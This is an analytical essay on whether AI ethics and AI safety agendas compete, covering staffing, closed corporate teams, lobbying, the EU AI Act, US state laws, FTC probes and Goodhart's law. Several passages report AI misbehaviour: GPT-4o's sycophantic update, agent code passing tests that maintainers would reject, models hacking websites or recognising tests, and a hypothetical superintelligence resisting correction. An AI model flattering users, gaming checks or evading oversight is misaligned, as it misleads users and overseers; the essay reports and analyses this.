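AI companies are the strongest competitors for researchers on either side. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* reports that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired employees away from EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, at three or four times their previous pay. Berger told Smith that government AI safety institutes also have trouble keeping staff.

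AI safety organisations pay people to change careers. By November BlueDot had awarded 95 grants, averaging about $59,000, to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity. The grants would be direct evidence of competition for staff if many recipients had previously worked on AI ethics, but BlueDot's totals don't show what jobs they left.

### The teams that companies closed

In November 2022, days after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company laid off about half its staff, including almost all of a team that studied the ethics of its algorithms. In 2021, that team had found that Twitter's ranking amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of the seven countries it studied. Australia's online safety regulator later reported that Twitter's trust and safety workforce, the people who deal with abuse and illegal content, had fallen from 4,062 to 2,849, and the number of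 engineers working on safety from 279 to 55. Musk was cutting costs throughout the company, and the layoffs began before ChatGPT was released.

Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in March 2023, shortly before the open letter that called for a pause. The team had about 30 people in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting about the reorganisation, in which an executive said the company's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. Microsoft kept a separate office for responsible AI and said it was investing more in such work, but the team it closed had helped designers apply the company's principles to products.

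Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, after the risk of human extinction from AI had become a mainstream subject, and moved most of the staff to generative AI products. Concern about superintelligence is unlikely to have driven the decision, since Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, publicly ridiculed the fear that AI would wipe out humanity.

Researchers working on long-term risk lost out in a similar way. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to find ways to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Less than a year later, the team's two leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". He left in a dispute with the company, so he was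 not neutral, but he was well placed to know what his team lacked.

These are a few prominent cases, and companies rarely publish the budgets that would show where the savings went. But in all four, the known reasons were cost or the race to release products, and there is no sign that money moved from one kind of safety work to the other. Leike joined Anthropic the same month to lead similar research. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's ethics team, co-founded a nonprofit, which has to raise its own money.

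## Do the two agendas compete for laws and regulators?

Some of the companies that closed their ethics or safety teams have also asked governments for regulation, usually of AI more powerful than anything they sell. Critics argue that executives warn of extinction to keep regulators focused on future models instead of current ones. A rule about superintelligence costs a company little today, they say, whereas a rule about biased hiring software or how chatbots respond to suicidal users would change products that already make money.

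### What companies asked for and what they fought

The best evidence for this charge is OpenAI's lobbying. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. *Time* reported the following month that OpenAI had privately lobbied the EU to soften its AI Act, arguing that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The company was asking for rules on future models while resisting rules on a current one. But it had made that argument to the EU in September 2022, before the public warnings of extinction began, so it did not need them to make its case.

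Donors worried about extinction also gained influence in Washington. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that these fellows would steer Congress towards focusing on distant risks and requiring licences that only large companies could afford. Congress has not passed a licensing law. The best-known AI law it has passed since then, the Take It Down Act, deals with intimate deepfakes.

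Defenders of the warnings reply that many of those giving them are academics with nothing to sell, such as Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. That answers the accusation of dishonesty, but companies could still benefit from an honest professor's warning. A better test of whether they benefit is how they react when a legislature takes the warnings seriously.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill called SB 1047, which would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to test whether they could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported it, and Anthropic said, after winning amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it regulated models by size, regardless of whether they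 were used for high-risk decisions. An argument about how people use AI today thus helped defeat a law on catastrophe, the reverse of what we would expect if concern about catastrophe distracted lawmakers from present harms.

The industry has kept fighting such laws. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored a safety law for advanced models.

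Elon Musk fits the charge best. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, supported SB 1047 and agreed in September 2026 that development should slow. Yet in April 2026 his company xAI sued over Colorado's law against discrimination by algorithms (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Still, SB 1047 would have set binding rules on catastrophic risk, and most of his competitors opposed it.

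The large companies have resisted both kinds of binding rules more often than they have traded one for the other. They are more comfortable with voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, industry leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026).

### The EU's AI Act

The EU put both kinds of danger into one law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by how people use them, with bans on some uses and strict duties for high-risk ones. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, later added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as large language models. They kept the chapter on high-risk uses.

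High-risk uses include credit scoring, hiring and decisions about welfare benefits. Companies that build systems for these uses will have to check their training data for bias, keep records and let people oversee the system. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have different duties. They must test the models for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for these developers lists four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

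The two sets of duties have moved at different speeds, because a 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus delayed the rules on high-risk uses:

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Bans added by the Digital Omnibus | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027, delayed from August 2026 |
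| Duties for high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028, delayed from August 2027 |

Under the Act's timetable, rules on catastrophic risk appear to be displacing rules on present harms. A company whose model might help someone build a weapon can already be fined, while a bank that uses biased credit scoring has another year before the Act's main duties apply to it.

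The EU attributes the difference to missing technical standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the Act, but the bodies writing the standards for high-risk systems missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one by October 2026. This explains only part of the difference, because the duties for general-purpose models took effect without standards. The Commission has not requested any for those models, and the code of practice serves as a substitute. Agreeing on a code for a few large developers is probably easier than agreeing on standards for every kind of bank, school and employer.

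Politics also played a part. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that officials described the amendment as "simplification" and as protecting Europe's competitiveness. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. Her criticism and the officials' reasons concern the burden on business, and neither depends on believing that extinction matters more than biased lending.

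The amendment also added restrictions on intimate deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. These additions suggest that the EU was still concerned about present harms.

Older European laws cover some of the gap. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision under data protection law if lenders rely on it heavily. People can then ask for a human to review the result. The Digital Services Act covers recommendation algorithms and already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not depend on profiling the user.

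### State laws in America

Congress has passed no general AI law, so most American rules written specifically for AI come from the states. Some cover discrimination or jobs, and others cover frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. The dates for Illinois and New York come from AI Law Tracker, and Mills reports on Connecticut's law.

| State law | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
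|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 3773 | Discrimination by AI in employment | In effect since January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | In effect since January 2026 |
| Connecticut CART Act | Includes a duty to disclose whether layoffs involved AI | In effect since October 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated decisions about people | Due on 1 January 2027, but xAI's lawsuit may affect enforcement |
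| New York RAISE Act | Safety of frontier models | Due on 1 January 2027 |

California's SB 53 is a milder successor to SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed the law. SB 53 does not address biased hiring programs. The Illinois law does, but it does not address models that help to make weapons.

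California also offers the best evidence for the distraction claim. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, but did not pass a bill on discrimination by automated decision systems. In 2025 it passed SB 53, also on catastrophic risks, but postponed a new version of the discrimination bill.

Legislators still found time for other present harms. In 2024 Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current uses of AI. In 2025 he signed a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a plan for responding to users who talk about suicide. The discrimination bills more likely failed because they would have affected so many organisations. SB 53 puts its main duties on a few AI developers. A law on automated decisions affects employers, landlords and hospitals across the state, and many of them lobbied against the bills.

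Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI, then weakened and delayed it. The legislature repealed and replaced the law in May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new version as focusing less on the technology and more on its results.

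Businesses are still asking for more time. In Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the US Chamber of Commerce asks Colorado to wait at least twelve months after publishing its final rules. The attorney general has offered to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber objects that this promise is not binding. It also complains that the state has not estimated the cost of compliance. These are ordinary objections to regulation and do not depend on any argument about superintelligence.

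Enforcement is uncertain as well. Mills reported in October that Colorado had suspended it after xAI sued over the original law.

### A narrower remit in London

When Britain's AI Safety Institute opened in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. The institute dropped its focus on bias when it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

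Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, denied that this was much of a change. He told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the institute had always had, and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, including through its Fairness Innovation Challenge (Parallel Parliament, 2025). That programme began with up to £400,000 in grants, while the team that became the institute began with £100 million. The gap shows that the government considered bias the less important subject, and makes Kyle's reassurance rather weak.

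Fear of extinction helped to create the institute in 2023, but it does not explain the 2025 change well. Kyle's examples of serious risks in the *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025) all concern security and crime. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and an agreement with Anthropic on AI's economic opportunities. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, saw the government turning instead to military and national security uses. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* cited the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign of this.

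Three days before the announcement, Britain and the United States had refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which called for AI to be inclusive and sustainable. Growth and national security were therefore already shaping British policy. The institute kept studying loss of control, as its 2026 tests show, so the change hurt work on bias more than work on extinction risk. But anyone who wanted to bring bias back into its remit would have had to persuade ministers interested in growth and crime, not researchers worried about superintelligence.

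### Changes to federal guidance in Washington

The Trump administration removed protections against both present harms and catastrophic risks. On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had covered bias as well as catastrophic risks. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law took down its guidance on hiring software the same month. In June the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its AI Action Plan in July, the administration told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to diversity and misinformation from its guidance on managing AI risks.

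In December 2025 Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law overrides state AI laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The order singled out Colorado's original law, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The order alleged that this law required companies to build ideological bias into their models, but Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* says the law never expressly did so.

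The FTC published its answer on 1 July 2026. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* sets out the reasoning. A state penalises a company when its software produces unequal results for different groups. To avoid the penalty, the company quietly changes accurate outputs while still advertising the system as accurate. This deceives its customers, which breaks federal law. Since a state cannot make a company break federal law, the FTC argues, the state's rule must give way. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that a company may be able to avoid the problem by being truthful about what its model is meant to do.

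The argument depends on fairness making software less accurate, which is only sometimes true. Correcting the hospital program that predicted cost also made it better at finding sick people, but evening out error rates between groups of borrowers can mean approving riskier loans. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accuses the FTC of treating every attempt to correct bias as if it reduced accuracy.

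EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argues that only Congress can override state AI laws and that a policy statement is an improper way to bypass Congress. But even a statement that does not bind the courts could deter companies from obeying Colorado's law.

The dates make it hard to blame fear of extinction for these decisions. The decisions began in January 2025, and the FTC made its proposal two months before the warnings of September 2026. For most of that period, the administration also dismissed talk of catastrophe. At the Paris summit, Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) links the proposal to complaints by Trump and other conservatives that chatbots are politically biased against them. The retreat from fair-lending rules similarly came from opposition to disparate-impact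 law.

A general turn against regulation therefore explains more than the distraction claim does, though hostility to diversity policies explains why work on bias suffered most. The administration has since become much stricter about safety incidents but has not resumed work on bias. If it now focuses only on dangerous models, the distraction claim could become more accurate than it was in 2025.

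### Alliances over state laws and a ban

The two movements have cooperated most closely against federal limits on state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. That would have blocked both Colorado's discrimination law and any future Californian law on frontier models. Child-safety campaigners, trade unions, civil-rights groups, AI safety groups and many Republican state officials opposed the measure. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

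The alliance nearly split two days earlier. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, an opponent of the ban, agreed to a five-year version with an exception for laws protecting children online. Child-safety groups thought the exception was too weak, and she withdrew her support. The episode shows how concessions to some members could split a coalition like this. Executive Order 14365 also contained a promise to leave state child-safety laws alone, along with criticism of Colorado's law on discrimination. A future deal might protect children and regulate frontier models but abolish the state laws on bias. The groups that got what they wanted would then have less reason to keep fighting.

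Some alliances have also supported new laws. SB 1047's sponsors included Encode Justice, which also campaigns on present harms. The bill was also supported by the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members were already worried about companies using AI to copy their faces and voices.

The most ambitious proposal so far is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. A week earlier, Sanders had spoken at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation in Washington, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Both sponsors are progressives, and Sanders had spent much of the previous year warning that AI would destroy jobs. His record shows that worrying about one danger doesn't have to stop someone from caring about the other.

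The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the summary by Sanders and Casar. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The bill defines superintelligence broadly, to include any system that can match human abilities across a wide range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Opponents could argue that some of today's models come close.

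*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is an existential catastrophe. His support for a ban on his employer's most ambitious work is hard to explain as a marketing tactic. Supporters of the bill also share the critics' distrust of executives. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) highlights the argument that "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules".

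The sponsors' summary does not mention bias, lending or children, so the bill would do little directly for people AI harms today. According to Cappelletti, it has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. There is no sign so far that it has displaced a bill on present harms.

### Consumer law and the FTC's investigation

Regulators do not always need a new law to deal with current products. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, whatever technology a company uses. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits.

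The FTC has used this law against biased AI before. In December 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security. The chain's software had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and was more likely to do so in areas with many black or Asian residents. In the summer of 2023, when public discussion of extinction was at its height, the FTC also opened an investigation into whether OpenAI's ChatGPT had harmed people by making false statements about them.

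The FTC began a wider investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under their states' consumer laws the same day.

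The FTC's investigation concerns both kinds of danger. It was prompted partly by unreleased models that hacked websites, the sort of behaviour AI safety researchers study. But the FTC is using a law designed for misleading advertisements and unfair charges, and the same documents may show whether a company misled parents about its chatbot's safety. In this case, alarm about dangerous models has brought more scrutiny to products already on sale.

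On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The company had predicted that the government would single it out, and Curi thinks the FTC's focus appears to support this. The FTC said people at other AI companies had also received demands, but did not name them.

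A regulator can demand evidence without finding that anyone broke the law, and consumer law has limits even when the regulator wins. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, so it tends to obtain an order and seek fines only if the company breaks it. Deception cases depend on what a company has told its customers, so a company that promises less about safety is harder to bring a case against. Enforcement also depends heavily on who runs the FTC. After using Section 5 in 2023 to punish a company for failing to prevent bias, the agency proposed in 2026 to use it against companies that try to prevent bias.

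## Do the two kinds of harm share causes and remedies?

One FTC investigation can cover both kinds of danger because the same companies often create both. The two dangers also share a technical cause. Developers often cannot measure what they want, so they build systems to maximise something they can measure instead. If that explains both a social media feed full of angry posts and a superintelligence with the wrong goals, work on either problem could help with the other.

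### When the measure replaces the goal

No formula can tell a worthwhile video from a worthless one, so a platform counts clicks. Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it a target. The same thing has happened with very different kinds of software:

| Goal | Proxy | Result |
|---|---|---|
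| Posts that people value | Clicks and replies | Twitter's algorithm picked angrier political posts, which users did not prefer |
| Extra care for the sickest patients | Predicted medical costs | Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score |
| Truthful, useful answers | Users' approval | ChatGPT flattered people |
| Finished software | Automated tests | Programmers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed |

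The last row concerns SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix real bugs in open-source software and automated tests check their work. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four programmers who maintain three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They would also have accepted only 68% of 47 human contributions that the projects had already adopted, so some rejections reflect strict or inconsistent reviewing. METR allowed for this by scoring the AI systems relative to that 68%.

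None of these proxies is useless. People do click on things they like, and sick patients do tend to cost more. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a very simple model to show when such a proxy becomes harmful:

measure = goal + error

If the errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are rare, and aiming for a high score still produces good results, though not as good as the score suggests. But if the errors are much more likely than the goal itself to take extreme values, the highest scores go with worse results than somewhat lower ones.

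Suppose a platform has 1,000 videos whose value to viewers is spread evenly from 0 to 10. The platform's scores match the true value of 995 of them. The other five are of average quality but have misleading titles, which add 50 points to their scores. The 100 videos with the highest scores have an average value of about 9.3, because only five of them are misleading. If the platform is more selective and takes only the top five, the average falls to 5, no better than picking videos at random, because all five are misleading.

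This is a reason to worry about more capable systems, because a system that is better at maximising a score is also better at finding the misleading videos. It also means a system can pass every test on a fixed set of examples and still fail in use on extreme cases the tests did not include.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

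OpenAI trains its models to score well on several reward signals. The April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. This change and others in the update had each looked like an improvement, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

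The checks before release failed for a similar reason. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, perhaps because it flattered them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The company's guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but it had no specific test for it and trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts. By Sunday 27 April, the company had realized this was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

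In its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

A second measure is a useful check on the first only if the two fail in different circumstances. Here both the new training signal and the user trial rewarded pleasing people, so the trial made the mistake look like a success. The testers' judgement was a different kind of evidence, and OpenAI has promised that such judgements can block future releases even when user trials look good.

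People in AI ethics can see this as a company releasing a product that might harm distressed users, even though its own staff had expressed doubts. People in AI safety can see it as a small case of misalignment, because training gave a model a tendency that its makers did not intend and their tests did not catch. Both descriptions are accurate. OpenAI's account gives no estimate of how many people the flattery harmed.

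### Where the likeness ends

Proxy failure can explain how a superintelligence might come to pursue the wrong goal, but not why people would be unable to correct it. That claim depends on the separate argument that a capable system would foresee attempts to change its goal and act to prevent them. A ranking algorithm does not plan to keep its goal. When Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, the software sorted posts by the new formula. GPT-4o did nothing to prevent its own replacement either.

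*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) uses Manheim and Garrabrant's classification to describe four ways a proxy can fail. The proxy may differ from the goal from the start, as medical cost differs from medical need. It may follow the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. Raising it may do nothing for the goal, as heating a thermometer does not warm the room. Finally, people may game the proxy.

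Of the ways a proxy can fail, only gaming requires an opponent. The researchers could improve the hospital program by choosing a better outcome to predict because the program was not working against them and did not hide its errors. A better proxy may not be enough for a system that can recognise when people are testing it, as some recent models can.

People can still check today's systems against the real goal, which also makes their harms easier to correct. Obermeyer and colleagues could count patients' illnesses, and the programmers could read the code. Overseers might be unable to judge directly the work of a system far more capable than they are, and would then have to rely on proxies alone.

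But many present harms have little to do with proxies. Grok made sexual images because people asked for them. If the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth are right, its software did what the company wanted. A feed that keeps people scrolling may be bad for them and good for a company that sells advertising. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a difference between the fields that fits these cases: AI safety researchers often blame a badly specified objective, while AI ethics researchers ask whose interests the objective serves. Better measurement cannot help when a company already has the objective it wants.

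### Could smaller harms add up to an existential catastrophe?

Present harms might also lead to an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. In a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligence causes extinction or permanent decline through an abrupt, large-scale event. In an accumulative one, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken societies until a shock they could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

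Her example takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and fake videos and personalised propaganda have made reasonable public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

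In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares this kind of risk with a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures did little visible damage and didn't lead to stricter rules. Eventually, low reserves left the whole system vulnerable to a shock. This comparison is the best argument for taking accumulation seriously, because it explains how people who would react to a disaster might fail to react to growing weakness.

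*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people could lose control without a sudden shock or a hostile AI. As AI systems replace people in the economy, culture and government, institutions no longer depend on people and gradually stop serving them.

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts leave out most of what people would do to prevent disaster. They include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down, he says, so in both, societies slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Kasirzadeh does allow for partial recoveries, but in her account of surveillance, public resistance only leads governments to watch people more closely.

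Recent events give Jedlička some support. Governments acted against Grok within days, and lawsuits led Meta to accept limits on how teenagers use its apps. But both were responses to visible harm, so neither shows that people would notice the kind of hidden weakness that Vredenburgh describes.

It is harder to show that damage would be permanent than that it would occur, because survivors might rebuild. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a recovered civilisation need not have today's institutions or technology. Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing Covid-19's rapid spread and economic effects. Covid-19 shows that a shock can reach every country within months, but it is poor evidence of permanent damage, since economies recovered.

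Bias seems unlikely to accumulate until society collapses. Discrimination in lending has done great harm for generations without causing a collapse. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, unfair treatment adds to inequality, but the immediate cause of the collapse is a cyberattack, which people already have good reasons to prevent. Bias could become more dangerous if every employer used similar software and the same people couldn't find work anywhere, but even that grave injustice would not be an obvious route to extinction.

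Manipulation is a more plausible candidate because it could damage the elections, courts and news organisations through which people correct other problems. The effects researchers have measured so far from altered feeds and chatbot conversations are small. Nobody knows whether such effects would build up over years, fade or cancel out.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, want researchers to find out whether the two kinds of harm share causes and remedies. They imagine someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply may be sympathetic and reasonable, and a reviewer who checked the replies one at a time would find nothing wrong. But over many conversations, the person may find it harder to consider any other explanation.

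Harm of this kind is hard to detect because there is no single event to investigate, people who become isolated may have other reasons for it, and an average can hide a small group who are getting worse. Li and colleagues present their example as a hypothesis, and note that people in some studies felt less lonely just after using an AI companion. They are right that a harm that is hard to measure may still exist, but the difficulty does not prove that it does.

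Accumulation also creates a problem for regulators who judge one product at a time. If each of 1,000 decisions to use AI adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, each may look worthwhile, but together they add a risk of about 1%. Many people would turn to the precautionary principle, which is roughly to avoid choices with a significant chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh objects that the principle does not specify whether to apply it to one decision or to the whole set, and that choice may change the answer.

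On present evidence, widespread manipulation and mass unemployment would plausibly leave societies less able to handle a catastrophe. The claim that these harms would cause an existential catastrophe by themselves has much less support.

### Remedies that serve both agendas and remedies that conflict

The two camps agree on more of the causes than their arguments suggest. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, observe that both blame competition between companies and a lack of accountability, and that both support many of the same policies. Richards and colleagues go further, and think that researchers can reduce existential risk by dealing with tangible, pressing problems, without making extinction a global priority. That is true of some remedies but not others:

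| Remedy | Effect on present harms | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Can show whether a lender or hospital treats groups differently | Can reveal dangerous abilities and behaviour |
| Incident reporting | Can reveal repeated failures, such as dangerous medical advice | Can reveal near misses, such as agents breaking into outside systems |
| Legal liability | Compensates victims and makes careless design expensive | Discourages carelessness, but nobody could collect damages after extinction |
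| Access for researchers | Lets outsiders test feeds on the people they may harm | Lets outsiders check companies' claims about their models |
| Appeals against automated decisions | Let people challenge a refused loan or treatment | Little direct effect |
| Protection of models against theft | Little direct effect | Keeps dangerous models away from criminals and hostile states |

Even the shared remedies have to work differently for each kind of harm. An auditor who checks mortgage prices needs records of thousands of borrowers, while one who checks an advanced model needs access before its release and people who know how to provoke bad behaviour. A rule that requires companies to report "incidents" may cover a break-in but miss biased pricing, because no single loan reveals the bias. Legislators who want the rule to cover both would have to name each one in it.

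Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, list insurance as a remedy alongside liability and regulation. Insurers collect a little money from many people to pay the few who suffer a loss. Insurance could therefore cover patients injured by faulty hospital software, but not a disaster that strikes everyone at once.

Kasirzadeh thinks the two routes to catastrophe require different institutions. Decisive risks would need central control of advanced AI, similar to the treaties that limit nuclear weapons, while accumulative risks would need many bodies that each monitor one part of society and share what they find. Vredenburgh suggests learning from central banks' stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock, but acknowledges that researchers still need to develop ways to measure how vulnerable societies are to AI.

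Some safeguards against one harm make another worse. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites research which found that methods for stopping language models from producing abusive text have also biased them against marginalised groups. It also mentions a proof that training a model both to protect people's private data and to withstand deliberate attempts to mislead it is harder than training it to do only one of these.

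The sharpest conflict is over whether companies should publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Anyone with the weights can run and study a model without the company's permission. This limits the power of a few large companies and helps people who cannot afford their prices. It also helps criminals, who can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Research may produce a filter that can tell a dialect from an insult, but it is unlikely to produce a way to publish a model so that only honest people can use it.

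### How often the two fields work together

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. The ethics papers came from two conferences that began in 2018. The safety papers came from an earlier review and 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, rated how seriously each paper discussed the other field and how far it combined ideas from both.

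Of the papers it could rate, 95.4% did little of either. Another 72 presented both fields' concerns without examining their disagreements, 59 addressed the disagreements and tried to find common ground, and 32 rejected the other field's approach.

The 95.4% figure is less serious than it sounds, because a paper about mortgage prices, for example, has no need to discuss superintelligence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this group "disengagement" and describe it as deliberate refusal, but the absence of a topic from a paper doesn't prove that anyone refused to discuss it. A quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers mentioned the other field, usually in passing.

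The ratings are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated 272 papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

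Only 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers confronted the other field, so the public quarrel gives a misleading impression of what most researchers write about.

The two fields shared several concerns, including systems that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, but approached them differently. On governance, for example, ethics researchers mostly studied who should be accountable, while safety researchers studied how to keep systems reliable. Among the 163 papers that did engage or combine ideas, about three quarters from each field discussed what evidence should support a claim that a system is safe. The problem of proxies applies here too, because a test score is only a stand-in for safety.

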